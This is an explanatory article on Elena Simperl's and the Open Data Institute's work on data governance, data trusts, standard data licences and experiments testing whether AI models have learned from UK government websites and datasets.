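# Elena Simperl on data governance, stewardship and data institutions for AI

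## Why does Simperl want to govern AI through its data?

Elena Simperl is a computer scientist who studies how people and machines produce knowledge together. She is a professor at King's College London and director of research at the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit that does research and advises governments on data. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and the AI specialist Nigel Shadbolt founded the ODI in 2012, according to Research Live's *Reforms needed for UK to benefit from AI, says ODI*. Simperl holds that the public can influence AI by influencing who collects the data behind it, who looks after that data and who may use it.

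Simperl came to this view from knowledge engineering, the field of her 2007 doctorate at the Free University of Berlin. Knowledge engineers write down what human experts know in a form that computers can process, usually as things ("retina", "glaucoma") and the links between them. In an interview that King's College London (2026) published in March, she said that gathering the right knowledge for this work is expensive and hard to scale, and that a system that learns from data about an unequal world may reproduce the inequality. These problems led her to ask how organisations can share data so that everyone gains.

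Her later jobs continued in that direction. She directed two European programmes, ODINE and Data Pitch, that helped start-ups build on open and shared data, and she moved from the University of Southampton to King's College London in 2020. In 2021 she became chief scientific adviser to data.europa.eu, the European Union's portal for government data (King's College London, *King's Professor appointed chief scientific adviser*, 2021). She took up her ODI post in March 2023, according to *Elena Simperl*, a profile on The Org, a website about company staff. Since June 2025 she has also co-directed the King's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The ODI publishes much of its policy work without naming an author, so not every ODI recommendation can be attributed to her.

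### Eye scans and five definitions

INSIGHT is a British database of more than 25 million retinal images, which the Open Data Institute described in 2024 as the largest of its kind in the world. Researchers use it to build AI that diagnoses degenerative disease. The scans a model learns from are its training data, a term that also covers text and any other records used in this way.

Data governance is how people make decisions about collecting, using and sharing data, such as which hospitals contribute scans, what researchers may do with them and whether a company may have a copy. Data stewardship is the work of collecting, maintaining and sharing the data responsibly. The Open Data Institute uses the term "data institution" for an organisation that does this work on behalf of others, often for public, educational or charitable aims. Its examples include UK Biobank, which looks after genetic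 data and samples from about half a million people.

INSIGHT's scans come from patients, and a panel with public participation decides who can use them, as the Open Data Institute reported after an event in October 2024. The scans are therefore not open data, which anyone can access, use and share for any purpose. A table of how many scans each hospital performs could be open.

### From dependence on data to public control

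The argument begins with a slogan that the Open Data Institute (ODI) borrowed from the AI community, "Without data, there is no AI". The ODI (2023) explained that developers need data to train a model and then to test it, and that users supply more once it is running. In the eye-scan case, developers train a model on one set of scans and test it on another, and a clinic then gives it a new patient's scan. If the training scans come mostly from one ethnic group, the model may miss disease in others. Few people would dispute that AI depends on data, but this dependence alone doesn't show that data is the best place to intervene.

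The argument depends on who has power over data, and the ODI says useful data is increasingly in the hands of large firms. In its 2024 article on access, it reported that nearly 14% of the most popular websites were blocking the crawler of Common Crawl, whose archive of web pages is widely used to train models. Some publishers wanted to protect their copyright, and some may have hoped to sell access privately. Google reportedly pays $60 million a year for the conversations on Reddit, a discussion site. Unlike most universities and small firms, large companies can afford such prices and the cost of going to court, and they already have stockpiles of data.

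These figures are from 2024 and describe a trend, not a monopoly. The ODI also wrote that year that the AI community relies on a handful of datasets that lack robust governance. Anyone can use Common Crawl's archive, so the problem there cannot be that one firm controls access. The ODI is worried about both private data that outsiders cannot use and public collections that nobody looks after well enough. Wider access would help only with the first problem, which is why stewardship has to be part of the proposal.

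Secrecy makes both problems harder to fix. The Open Data Institute's profile *Elena Simperl* describes her work as a response to AI systems that rely on data the public "can't see, understand, or challenge". If a patient and her doctor can't find out whose scans trained a diagnostic model, neither can object that it wasn't trained on people like her.

The ODI concludes from this that the public can act on data access and stewardship. Whoever stewards data decides who gets it, for what purpose and to whose benefit, and non-specialists can answer those questions. Patients can sit on INSIGHT's access panel, for example, though they could not usefully observe a training run. The ODI sees responsible stewardship as a middle course between two bad futures. In "data hoarding", a few organisations keep the benefits of data while society bears the harm. In "data fearing", people distrust the collectors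 so much that they withhold data that could have done some good.

The conclusion holds best for data that someone still controls access to. INSIGHT's panel can refuse a company access because the scans are not on the public web. Nobody can withhold text that crawlers copied years ago, so the public would have to rely on copyright law, data protection law or disclosure rules.

### A shared pool and many voices

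Simperl's stated aims go beyond good stewardship. In the March 2026 interview she called it essential to build "a shared pool of free, trusted and accurate knowledge" that everyone can use. Speaking for King's, she also said that the private sector had driven most of AI's recent progress, and that the university wanted "many voices" to help decide how AI develops and what people use it for.

Simperl takes the early web as her example for AI. When she joined the advisory board of OpenUK, an industry body for open technology, she said that AI raised questions which technologists should not settle alone. In King's College London's *King's scientist joins prestigious AI Advisory Group* (2024), she added that more and more models were being released under open licences, but that the world was still far from "a genuinely open public infrastructure for AI". She contrasted today's closed corporate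 platforms with the open, participatory early web, which she credited with huge social and economic benefits.

Creating a free pool of data and giving many people a say in AI are separate proposals, and the first does not bring about the second. Google could use a free pool just as freely as a hospital could. Hundreds of thousands of volunteers decide what Wikipedia's articles contain, and anyone may train a model on those articles, but writing one gives a volunteer no say over the model. Some data, such as INSIGHT's scans, could not go into a free pool at all. For many voices to count, people need a right to take part in decisions, and that right has to come from institutions or from law.

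### The ODI's programme and its five actions

The Open Data Institute (ODI) turned these ideas into a research programme, led by Simperl, in November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. AI engineers had coined the term "data-centric AI" to argue for more attention to the data they feed into models. The ODI broadened it to include the infrastructure around that data, such as tools, standards, working practices and communities. The programme aims to make data ready for AI, make it accessible and usable, and make AI systems use it responsibly. Its funders include the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Omidyar and the UK government's technology department, and the ODI named Microsoft among its collaborators. Readers may want to consider these ties when judging the programme's advice, which concerns both the government and large AI firms.

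In July 2024, just after a general election had brought Labour to power, the ODI published a white paper called "Building a better future with data and AI". Its press text, which MadTech's *Fundamental issues* (2024) reproduces, quotes Shadbolt and not Simperl. The paper called on the new government to take five actions:

1. Ensure broad access to high-quality, well-governed data from the public and private sectors, so that many kinds of developer can compete.
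2. Enforce data protection and labour rights in the data supply chain.
3. Give people more of a say in how others share and use data for AI.
4. Update intellectual property law so that developers train models in ways that build trust and empower those with a stake.
5. Increase transparency about the data behind high-risk AI models.

Broad access has moved furthest. The ODI wanted funding for large, well-made datasets and new ways to access government and company data. Labour had already promised a National Data Library to provide access to public-sector data, and the ODI has since built a prototype of one, as The Stack's *Elena Simperl* notes. For company data, the Data (Use and Access) Act of June 2025 gave ministers powers to set up "smart data" schemes, which let customers have a firm share their data with another provider. These schemes are useful for switching banks or energy suppliers,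 but they fall far short of opening company data to people who build AI.

The second action concerns the people who label images, filter out violent material and correct chatbots' output. The Open Data Institute cited reports of Kenyan workers earning less than $2 an hour, and of more than two million people doing such work in the Philippines. It asked the government to police British labelling firms and press for better conditions abroad. It also pointed to a joint statement on data protection in which twelve national regulators, including Britain's, warned that mass scraping of personal information can amount to a reportable data breach. Progress on labour has been slow. In 2025 TriplePundit, a news site on business and sustainability, found that American and European regulators had addressed AI's effects on workers who use it or face it in recruitment, but not the labellers. It added that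 a ban on importing goods made with forced labour is hard to enforce when the product arrives as a data transfer. In February 2026 the German development agency, GIZ, was still setting out policy options, in the series that includes *Fragmented Responsibility* (2026).

The Open Data Institute (ODI) acknowledged that giving people a say in AI is hard. Its *Policy intervention 5* cites research suggesting that small communities can do little to shape the largest models directly, because the companies hold so much more power, and that taking part in the governance of a specific field looks more promising. It also describes an experiment in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, drew up principles for a model from the opinions of about 1,000 Americans. The resulting model was slightly less biased than the standard one and equally capable. But a company can stop asking for opinions,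 so this falls well short of the delegated control that the ODI wanted the government to explore. Amendments proposed to an earlier data bill would have let intermediaries exercise people's data rights for them, including in negotiations with AI developers, but the bill fell when the 2024 election was called. The ODI said that its successor, which became the 2025 Act, took some positive steps and that data for AI needed more specific work.

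The Open Data Institute's aims conflict over intellectual property. Strong copyright protects writers and artists, but if developers can train only on licensed work, the richest firms gain. Its *Policy intervention 2* therefore advised against a single rule for all works, since terms that suit recorded music could keep scientific papers out of medical research. It favoured collective bargaining, in which the bodies that already manage rights for musicians or authors would negotiate with AI developers. In December 2024 the government opened a consultation on letting developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner opts out. Creative industries opposed this, and the 2025 Act only required ministers to report on the matter.

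The white paper's last action covers transparency about high-risk models, which is narrower than the standard Simperl sets for her own field. In King's College London's *Meet Professor Elena Simperl*, she says that an open approach needs "full transparency about training data, processing methods, and decision-making". In December 2024, the ODI launched an index of how much AI providers disclose. It was then still waiting for the government's promised AI bill, and wanted the bill to cover data as prominently as models.

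### Does data matter without computing power?

An obvious objection is that training a large model also takes enormous computing power and scarce, expensive staff, so a technology giant would get far more out of the same data than a university would. Wider access could even widen the gap, because the firms with the most computing power would also get the data for free. The premises of this objection appear in the ODI's own texts. Its launch statement for the programme lists access to data, computing and AI talent as roadblocks for small firms, and its article on access cites the UK competition regulator, which wants developers to have access to "data, compute, expertise and capital".

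In the March 2026 interview, Simperl acknowledged that companies command vast computational resources while universities struggle to get the computing power they need "to compete or provide independent analysis". Independent analysis matters to her wider argument because an outsider who receives a dataset but cannot run experiments on it may be unable to check what a company says about its model. She asked philanthropists to support fellowships, doctoral places and universities' "data capabilities". That would pay for people and data work, but it might not buy many processors. The ODI's later manifesto for the European Union addresses the computing shortage more directly. Computer Weekly reports in *ODI tells EU to balance AI safeguards with innovation promotion* that the manifesto calls for broader access to "data, infrastructure, and skills" and backs the EU's AI Factories, which offer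 smaller firms supercomputing as well as data.

This reply treats data as one of several ways to govern AI, which is a weaker claim than the slogan but easier to defend. How much access to data matters depends on the model. A hospital team that wants to detect one eye disease needs good scans and fairly modest computing, so the whole project may depend on access to INSIGHT. The same access would do little to change who can afford to build a general-purpose model at the frontier. But this objection applies mainly to the hope that sharing data will spread power, and less to control over data. Even a company with unlimited processors can't get real patients' scans until somebody agrees to provide them, and INSIGHT's panel can attach conditions when it agrees.

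## How should organisations share data that cannot be open?

A hospital can't publish its patients' eye scans, and a company that runs charging points for electric cars may not want rivals to see which ones are busy. Both might still share their data with somebody they trust. In October 2017 the computer scientist Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti, who then ran the AI company BenevolentTech, proposed "data trusts" for this purpose in a review the UK government had commissioned on how to grow the AI industry. The aim of the trusts, as quoted by Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, was to "facilitate the sharing of data" between organisations that hold it and organisations that want to develop AI with it.

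The review described data trusts as "proven and trusted frameworks and agreements" (quoted in O'Hara's *Data Trusts*, 2019), a phrase that could cover almost any good contract. Hall later explained that she and Pesenti had meant the term broadly. In her foreword to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021), she wrote that "data trust" had since also acquired a literal meaning, in which trust law governs the data. In a legal trust, trustees look after an asset, such as a house, for the benefit of other people, and a court can step in if they neglect their duty.

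### Three meanings of one term

In October 2018 the ODI defined a data trust as "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data". The ODI explained that organisations or individuals who hold data give trustees some of their rights to control it, and the trustees decide who gets access and why. In 2020 Jack Hardinges, who led the ODI's work on data institutions, added that the stewardship must be "fiduciary". A fiduciary owes someone undivided loyalty, as a lawyer does to a client.

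Delacroix and Lawrence (2019), in *Bottom-up data Trusts*, start with the people the data describes. Someone who uses a fitness app already has legal rights over her data, such as the right to demand a copy. She has little bargaining power alone, but if 100,000 users pooled their rights, a trustee could negotiate with the company for all of them. Delacroix and Lawrence want this arrangement to be a trust in the full legal sense.

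*Data protection by design* (Stalla-Bourdillon, Thuermer and colleagues, 2020), a commentary that Simperl co-wrote, defines a data trust most loosely, as "a legal, technical, and organizational structure for enabling the sharing of data". The definition requires neither an independent trustee nor a duty of loyalty. A group of firms could therefore pool their data, run the pool themselves and call it a data trust, whereas the ODI would expect them to give up some control.

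| Account | What people hand over | Who decides on access | What constrains the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardinges, for the ODI | Some control over data, usually an organisation's | Independent trustees | Fiduciary duty, in any suitable legal form |
| Delacroix and Lawrence | Individuals' rights over their personal data | Trustees acting for those individuals | Trust law, with a court overseeing |
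| Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues | Access to organisations' data | The trust, under rules its members agree | Data protection law and an agreed process |

How a data trust is defined affects how much data AI developers would get. Hardinges expected the ODI's kind of trust to apply "a fairly significant degree of friction" to sharing, because independent trustees will sometimes refuse. The government had backed data trusts for nearly the opposite reason. An assessment the ODI commissioned from the consultancy London Economics describes the case for public support as higher productivity and cheaper AI research.

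### What the ODI's pilots tested

The ODI ran three pilots between December 2018 and the end of March 2019. The government's Office for AI funded two of them, and the public agency Innovate UK funded the third. Simperl was still at the University of Southampton and the pilots were not her work, but she and Johanna Walker wrote a separate report for the Office for AI on alternative models of data trust, according to the biographies of Thuermer, Walker and Simperl.

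The wildlife pilot, with the conservation technology network WILDLABS, covered images and sound recordings from the wild and from border controls that could help train software to detect illegal trade. The ODI found a conflict of interest between academics who collect such data for research and developers who want to build applications with it. In the food waste pilot, the ODI and the charity WRAP studied how businesses track waste along the supply chain, what stops them from sharing the figures, and which legal structures might work in several countries. The third pilot, with the Royal Borough of Greenwich and the Greater London Authority, looked at commercially sensitive data from charging-point suppliers, car clubs and parking sensors, and at energy use in social housing with communal heating.

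These projects were pilots only in a loose sense, because they produced reports and designs but no working data trust that the ODI could point to afterwards. The ODI said at the time that it was borrowing methods from service design and deliberately leaving the structure of a trust open. WILDLABS was still looking for money to set one up when the findings came out in April 2019. A year later, Hardinges wrote that people kept asking the ODI to show them some data trusts. His examples were older or unrelated bodies, such as UK Biobank and HiLo, which analyses safety data from about 3,500 ships.

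The ODI's findings therefore deserve somewhat less weight. It reported that data trusts give individuals and small organisations a greater say over data, but this was a prediction based on the designs, since nobody had yet had a say in a functioning trust. It also reported "huge demand" around the world. Hardinges later wrote that much of it had been "top down", and he wanted research into whether citizens in a particular place would want a data trust.

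The lawyers who worked on the pilots advised against using trust law because a legal trust needs property for the trustees to hold and, in their view, data can't be that property under existing law. The law professor Ben McFarlane replied in October 2019 that people's rights over data could be the property instead, and Delacroix and Lawrence take a similar view. This argument works best for personal data. A record of which charging points are free may not describe any particular person, so there may be no personal rights to put into the trust. The ODI decided it could leave the dispute unresolved because a company or charity can also impose independence and fiduciary duties. UK Biobank, for example, is a charitable company whose directors also act as charity trustees.

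The pilots also did not settle how data trusts would be funded. The ODI suggested that governments or philanthropists could fund trusts for problems such as climate change. Hardinges thought that the organisations contributing data might also pay, if sharing it served their own aims, and that some trusts would charge for access. He warned against trusts selling analysis of the data, because they might then crowd out the users they were meant to serve.

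### Process before legal form

Stalla-Bourdillon and her co-authors, who include Simperl, avoid the dispute about trust law and argue that the "most effective way" to make data sharing trustworthy is to concentrate on workflows rather than legal forms. The article's contribution list credits Stalla-Bourdillon, a legal scholar, with conceiving the work, and Simperl with reviewing, editing and obtaining the funding.

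They build on Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. The article requires whoever controls personal data to build in technical and organisational safeguards, and regulators can fine those who don't up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. The authors think people pay too much attention to the technical side. They want an organisation to decide who is responsible for which decision before it chooses its software.

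Their scenario is a group of organisations that pool data, much of it personal or anonymised, in order to innovate with it. Suppose that they are three supermarket chains which want to predict how much fresh food will go unsold, and that they plan to pool their loyalty-card records. The authors derive eight steps from the GDPR's principles, and the chains would have to:

1. Define the purpose, which here is to predict waste.
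2. Identify the legal basis for sharing the records.
3. Cut the data down to what the purpose requires. Names and addresses can go, and if the chains can anonymise the records, they should.
4. Decide how long to keep the data.
5. Check that the data are accurate.
6. Verify that the processing is fair.
7. Define who may have access, and prevent anyone else from reading or altering the records.
8. Log what happens to the data, and preferably assess the risks before starting.

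The authors then divide the practical work into three layers. In the data layer, before anything goes into the pool, each chain trains its staff, names the people with authority to decide, and follows common rules for recognising personal data and removing identifiers. In the access layer, the chains share metadata with approved parties, so a start-up could learn that the pool holds three years of weekly sales for each shop without seeing the sales figures. The records can sit in one central store or stay with each chain, as long as someone can audit the transfers.

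The process layer covers each request to use the data. The start-up gets only totals if those are enough, and only the necessary columns if it needs raw records. The trust assesses the risk of each use and reassesses it when the purpose changes. A start-up with permission to predict unsold lettuce would have to apply again before using the data to guess which shoppers have diabetes.

Much of this comes from Data Pitch, the European programme that Simperl led. From January 2017 to December 2019, it connected companies and public bodies that held closed data with start-ups and other small firms that wanted to use it. Applicants browsed metadata on a platform before they saw any data. Data providers and small firms had to describe the data they planned to share or use, and the organisers suggested ways to reduce the risk. The small firms signed an ethics statement, everyone signed contracts,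 and some users had to carry out a formal data protection impact assessment. In most cases the data then moved to the small firm's computers or to a cloud service that it paid for. The provider could no longer see directly what happened to the data, so it had to rely more on the contract to control how the data was used.

The authors concluded from the programme that no single employee can decide whether to share data, so lawyers, security experts, data scientists and business strategists all have to take part, with support from senior managers. They also concluded that the group needs an agreed procedure for choosing safeguards. Data Pitch is good evidence that small firms and large data holders can work this way. It is weaker evidence that process protects people better than legal form does, because the authors don't compare the programme with sharing under an independent trustee, or measure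 how much harm the safeguards prevented.

### Who speaks for the people in the data?

The supermarkets' customers take no part in any of the eight steps, but they benefit from some of them, since a thief can do less damage with pooled data that contains no names. Under the GDPR, a regulator can also punish a supermarket chain that skips the process.

But the chains choose the purpose and judge what is fair. They could use the pool to work out which neighbourhoods would tolerate higher prices. Even if they minimised the data, logged every query and deleted the records on time, the customers would still pay more. If the chains had truly anonymised the records, the GDPR would not apply. Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues recognise part of this problem, quoting government guidance which warns that people can also develop intrusive or damaging policies from "less identifiable data". They propose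 a risk assessment that covers people's rights and freedoms, but the organisations that want to use the data would carry it out.

Under a fiduciary duty, trustees who owed loyalty to the customers would have to consider whether the new prices were good for those customers, and might have to answer to a court. But it is difficult to decide who should be owed that loyalty. In 2018 the ODI counted a trust's beneficiaries as including both the researchers and developers who receive data and the people who benefit from what they make. Trustees of the supermarkets' pool might then owe a duty to the start-up as well as to the customers. Delacroix and Lawrence avoid this conflict by making the people who contribute their rights the beneficiaries, though a loyal trustee may still misjudge what those people want.

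Organisations can involve the public in decisions about how data is shared. In 2020, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Understanding Patient Data, a programme at the Wellcome Trust, commissioned a representative survey of 2,095 people in the UK. Of those surveyed, 75% thought that the public should be involved in decisions about how the National Health Service (NHS) uses data. But 63% didn't know that the NHS gives outside organisations access to data, so they couldn't have objected to it.

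INSIGHT, the eye-scan database, has tried participation. From 2020, the ODI and the charity Action Against Age-related Macular Degeneration helped it set up a Data Trust Advisory Board. According to HDR UK, the national institute for health data research, INSIGHT's chief data officer reviews each application for access and passes it to the board, whose members, including patients and the public, serve in a private capacity. Pasquarelli, a consultant on the project, wrote that the board also developed its own criteria for access.

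The board advises on who can use the scans, although the ODI has described it as a panel that decides. HDR UK's *INSIGHT eye hub* calls the board's recommendation "advisory", and the NHS bodies that control the data remain responsible for it. The advice can still affect a deal. In negotiations with one company, INSIGHT drew on the board's recommendation and on earlier work with patient groups, and the company accepted a non-exclusive licence, which left INSIGHT free to license the same data to others. HDR UK credits this outcome to public involvement, although it can't show what the company would have accepted without it. Moorfields Eye Hospital, one of INSIGHT's partners, says that the board still scrutinises every application. It also reports that the programme covers its running costs from revenue and reinvests money in the NHS, whereas the pilots never settled who would pay.

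Most accounts of the board come from organisations that run INSIGHT or helped to build it, and the board's members can't speak for every patient whose scans are in the database. Still, participation and process work well together at INSIGHT. Any workflow needs someone to define the purpose and judge fairness, and INSIGHT shows that patients can help with both. The supermarkets could give their customers the same role, but the 2020 workflow doesn't require them to.

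### Can standard licences make sharing easier?

A panel makes sense for sensitive data with many applicants, but it would be a heavy burden for a small archive that wants to share some recordings. Such an archive mostly needs a data licence, an agreement that sets the conditions for accessing, using and sharing a dataset. Organisations often write their own licences, so a developer who combines ten datasets may have to reconcile ten contracts. Small companies often lack the lawyers that large companies have for this work.

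The ODI and Duke University's engineering school jointly studied the problem through 15 interviews and an online survey across eight jurisdictions. *How might standard contract terms help unlock responsible AI data sharing?* (Carey-Wilson et al., 2025) summarises the results. Carey-Wilson worked in the data-centric AI programme that Simperl leads.

Many licences use the term "non-commercial", but few define it. It can therefore be unclear whether a university may train a model on a non-commercial dataset and later license the model to a company, or whether a charity may charge for a service that depends on such a dataset. Academic and non-profit organisations told the researchers that they struggled to tell which activities the term allows, and some may avoid a dataset for fear of breaking its licence. Attribution is also harder for a model's answer than for a photograph, because the answer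 may draw on millions of records without reproducing any of them.

The researchers propose standard licence terms that people can combine. Every licence would share a core with fixed definitions, and the parties would add optional clauses, for example for health data or a country's laws. Alternatively, they could choose from a short menu of complete licences, as people already do with Creative Commons licences for copyrighted work. Some participants also wanted ethical restrictions, but others worried that a licence that refers to a code of conduct becomes uncertain when the code changes.

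Fifteen interviews can reveal problems and how people describe them, but not how many deals fail over the word "non-commercial" or whether a standard licence would have saved those deals. Carey-Wilson and colleagues nevertheless call standardised licences "a potential game-changer". MLCommons, the industry consortium that funded the study through an unrestricted grant, writes more cautiously that the lack of such licences "may create significant barriers". MLCommons has its own interest in the subject because it develops Croissant, a metadata format that can carry licence terms.

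A shared standard can also be unfair to some of the people who use it. Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, propose an alternative, the Nwulite Obodo licence, whose terms depend on where the licensee is. According to the Open Source Initiative's *New licensing initiatives for AI training data*, users in developing countries pay no royalties, while those in richer countries have stronger obligations to share what they make. A modular scheme could include a clause like this, but each added option makes the licences less standard.

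Developers may also reject a carefully designed licence. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research organisation, wrote one that sorted datasets by risk and required reports on new uses. According to the Open Source Initiative, the institute applied it to Dolma, a dataset for training language models, but switched to a more permissive licence after objections from the community. Developers haven't yet had the chance to adopt or reject the ODI and Duke proposal. *AI-Ready Licenses*, an unsigned catalogue entry, lists it as in progress, with its latest update in March 2025.

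The closest example of uptake is in British energy. Under guidance from the regulator, Ofgem, energy networks presume that their data should be open and restrict a dataset only where they find a risk of harm. They had no common licence for the restricted data, so the Energy Networks Association commissioned the ODI and Pinsent Masons to design one. The association published its Network Shared Licensing Agreement in October 2025. *ENA publishes new data access guidance* (Evison, 2025) reported that the agreement would give trusted third parties conditional access to detailed asset maps and network capacity data, which a housing developer could use to see where the grid can take new homes. The ODI recommended testing the licence with different users and exploring optional clauses, much as in the Duke proposal. Energy is a favourable case, though, because the networks share a regulator and an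 association, and a map of cables raises fewer privacy questions than a medical scan.

The ODI launched its newest project in this area, the "interchange for data and enterprise AI" (IDEA), in 2026 with the software company SAP as founding sponsor. It offers research and peer learning to help companies prepare their own data for AI. Despite its name, firms don't exchange data through it, and the launch plans include no common data pool or licence.

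One IDEA project does continue the argument of the 2020 paper. The ODI's *Machine-readable governance* (September 2026) announces research into writing rules about data in a form that software can check when an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) requests a record. An agent can read a file, query a database and combine the results within seconds, and data collected for one purpose may be used for another. Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues wanted a fresh risk assessment for every new purpose, but people can't assess risks that quickly. The ODI is now testing whether existing vocabularies can express a rule such as "use these records only to predict waste" precisely enough for a computer to enforce it. The research has only begun, and the company would still write the rule.

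## Does open government data reach AI systems?

Trusts, panels and licences are for data that some people should not have. The share of English households with a working smoke alarm needs no such protection, and the Home Office publishes it for anyone to use. The difficulty for people and AI systems is finding figures like this and using them correctly.

### Open data as public infrastructure

In a published talk, *Open data infrastructure in the age of generative AI* (2026), Simperl called open data infrastructure "an essential source of growth and innovation". The term compares open data to something like a road. A council builds a road without knowing who will drive on it, and a statistics office can't predict who will need its population estimates. Unlike a road, a dataset doesn't get congested when more people copy it, so vetting each user would mostly deter people who might have done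 something useful.

Simperl adds that, for open data, free to use "does not have to mean free to access", which seems to allow charging heavy users for a fast connection.

The Open Data Institute (ODI) argues that publishing government data can help AI developers and improve the answers that chatbots give citizens about public services. The UK government already publishes a great deal of text on its websites and many datasets on its portal, data.gov.uk. But AI companies rarely disclose their training data, so in 2024 the ODI researcher Neil Majithia and Simperl looked for indirect ways to find out whether models had learned from this material.

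### Making models "forget" benefit rules

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word of a text. Unlearning reverses this for chosen texts. In *Methods to Assess the UK Government's Current Role as a Data Provider*, Majithia and Simperl (2024) used 1,000 steps of unlearning to make each model worse at predicting 20 government web pages on welfare. They used passages from a Wikipedia article on English constitutional law to preserve the models' other abilities. If a model then made more mistakes about benefits, the pages had presumably contributed to its earlier answers.

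They did this to five small models: two versions each of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma, and one of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each model answered 18 questions about British welfare, plus a control question about welfare in the United States, before and after unlearning. Majithia marked all 190 answers against the government's pages and counted wrong, missing and invented facts.

In one example, a single parent with a low-paid part-time job asks whether she can claim Child Benefit and how it might affect her other benefits. Before unlearning, a Llama model answered that Child Benefit counts as household income when Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit, is calculated, and Majithia marked this as correct. After unlearning, the model said Child Benefit interacts with income-based Jobseeker's Allowance and another old benefit that Universal Credit replaces, and he marked this as an error.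 The first answer looks wrong too, since Universal Credit rules don't count Child Benefit as income, although it does count towards the cap on a household's total benefits.

The number of knowledge errors rose by 42.6% on average. The models wrote about as fluently as before, and their answers to the American question stayed about as good.

The increase in errors varied a lot by question. Answers about mental health support for veterans barely changed, while answers about claiming Child Benefit abroad or Universal Credit as a student got much worse. Majithia and Simperl searched Google for each question and counted how many of the first ten non-government sites could answer it. Errors tended to rise more when fewer of those sites could. They concluded that models depend most on government pages for topics that few other sites cover.

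This is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. Unlearning targets the wording of a page, but it may also damage what the model learned about the same fact from a charity or a newspaper, so the 42.6% could overstate what the government's pages contributed. The link with Google results is some evidence against this, because it suggests that other sources filled some gaps. However, Universal Credit and Child Benefit accounted for 15 of the 20 erased pages and most of the badly affected questions, whereas only one erased page covered mental health support in the armed forces. The models may have lost more where the researchers erased more. Erasing 20 similar pages from a charity's website would have made a useful comparison, and a second marker might have caught mistakes like the one about Child Benefit.

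### Recalling figures from data.gov.uk

The second experiment tested whether models could reproduce numbers from data.gov.uk. Majithia and Simperl chose five datasets, on smoke alarms, police stop and search, injuries to rail workers, deaths from air pollution and farm prices. One correct answer was that police in England and Wales carried out 52.6 stops and searches per 1,000 Black people in 2020/21.

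The researchers gave the basic version of each model the start of a sentence or a spreadsheet row to complete. They tried four wordings, each with zero, one and five worked examples, such as earlier years' figures. They also put one direct question to the chatbot version, making 13 attempts per dataset for each model family. Across five datasets and three model families, the models got five of 195 attempts right. Majithia and Simperl concluded that "data.gov.uk is not a data provider for AI".

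The control data weaken that conclusion. The researchers also asked the models for the Bank of England's interest rate and the UK's population, which news outlets often report, and only Llama got any of these right. Gemma's and Qwen's failure to recall rail injuries is therefore weak evidence about the portal. A model may be unable to reproduce a particular number from a table even if it was trained on that table. The stop-and-search and air pollution figures had also appeared well beyond data.gov.uk, yet the models almost never recalled them. The result does support the more modest warning that small models without a search tool are a poor source of official statistics.

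### How the findings grew in public

In February 2025 Simperl and Majithia described both experiments in a Computer Weekly article, *Why the UK must lead on data to unlock AI’s full potential*. They wrote about models "such as ChatGPT and Gemini", but the paper did not test either and lists its reliance on a few small models as a limitation. They also blamed inaccurate answers on sources such as social media posts and opinion articles, but neither experiment traced a wrong answer to such a source. The Open Data Institute had made much the same claims a month earlier in its response to the government's AI plan.

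In written evidence to Parliament, the Open Data Institute (ODI) went further, telling a committee that government data was not AI-ready, "based on testing more than 13,500 pages". According to the Computer Weekly article, 13,556 is the number of data.gov.uk pages that Common Crawl had collected by April 2024. The recall experiment used five datasets, so committee members could have thought the test was much larger than it was. Simperl was more careful in her March 2026 talk. She noted the poor performance on the controls on a slide but kept the conclusion.

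### Asking chatbots about government services

The ODI has since built a much larger test with NASA researchers, described in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), which Simperl co-authored. The researchers collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the government's main website. From these, a Qwen model wrote 22,066 question-and-answer pairs, imitating how people ask for advice on forums such as Reddit. One question is whether a parent can stop an ex-partner from getting a passport for their child. The researchers tested 11 models, although Simperl's slides give the number as ten.

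Their scoring method splits both the reference answer and the model's answer into single claims. Precision, P, is the share of the model's claims that the reference supports. Recall, R, is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference, up to a maximum of 1. The score is 2PR/(P + R). If a reference contains five facts and a model makes ten claims, five of them supported, then P is 0.5, R is 1 and the score is about 0.67. The method therefore penalises padding as well as errors.

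Without worked examples, average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median of 0.96 but an average of only 0.81, because most of its answers were nearly perfect and some were very bad, and users can't easily tell which kind they have received. The models declined to answer at most 1.4% of the time, and their answers included far more than gov.uk does. Concise examples made six models' answers shorter, but five of those models also became less accurate. Some free-to-download models scored about as well as the commercial ones, so the paper advises governments not to tie themselves to a single supplier.

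The scores may be too high. Claude 4.5 Haiku made almost 17 more claims per answer than the reference had facts. For it to average 0.87, the judge, a small Llama model, must have accepted about three-quarters of its claims, which is probably more than the number of facts in a reference of some 500 characters. However, the authors checked 100 outputs by hand and found that the judge's ratings agreed well with people's. The reference answers also go out of date quickly as policy changes.

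High median scores suggest that text from gov.uk, or text that repeats it, reaches the models. The benchmark doesn't test whether datasets reach them. The models also didn't search the web, as many chatbots now can, so the answers the public gets may score differently.

A live connection lets a model use official information that was never in its training data. In 2026 the Government Digital Service (GDS) and the National Archives tried this with legislation and court judgments, using MCP, an open standard for linking AI systems to outside data. GDS found in early tests that the link improved answers significantly compared with training data alone, according to Think Digital Partners' *GDS and National Archives pilot highlights importance of data maturity for AI* (2026). GDS's *Data maturity the foundation for AI ready public sector data* (2026) reports that the National Archives' legal data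 was "already close to being AI ready". This helped the project, but many other public bodies have far messier data.

### Can a search find the right dataset?

A live connection helps only if the system finds the right dataset. Portals match a user's words against metadata, which publishers often leave incomplete. *Keywords are not always the key* (Gan, Das and colleagues, 2025), which Simperl also co-wrote, found that 39% of the 1,263 datasets on London's portal had no keywords and 18% had no valid download link.

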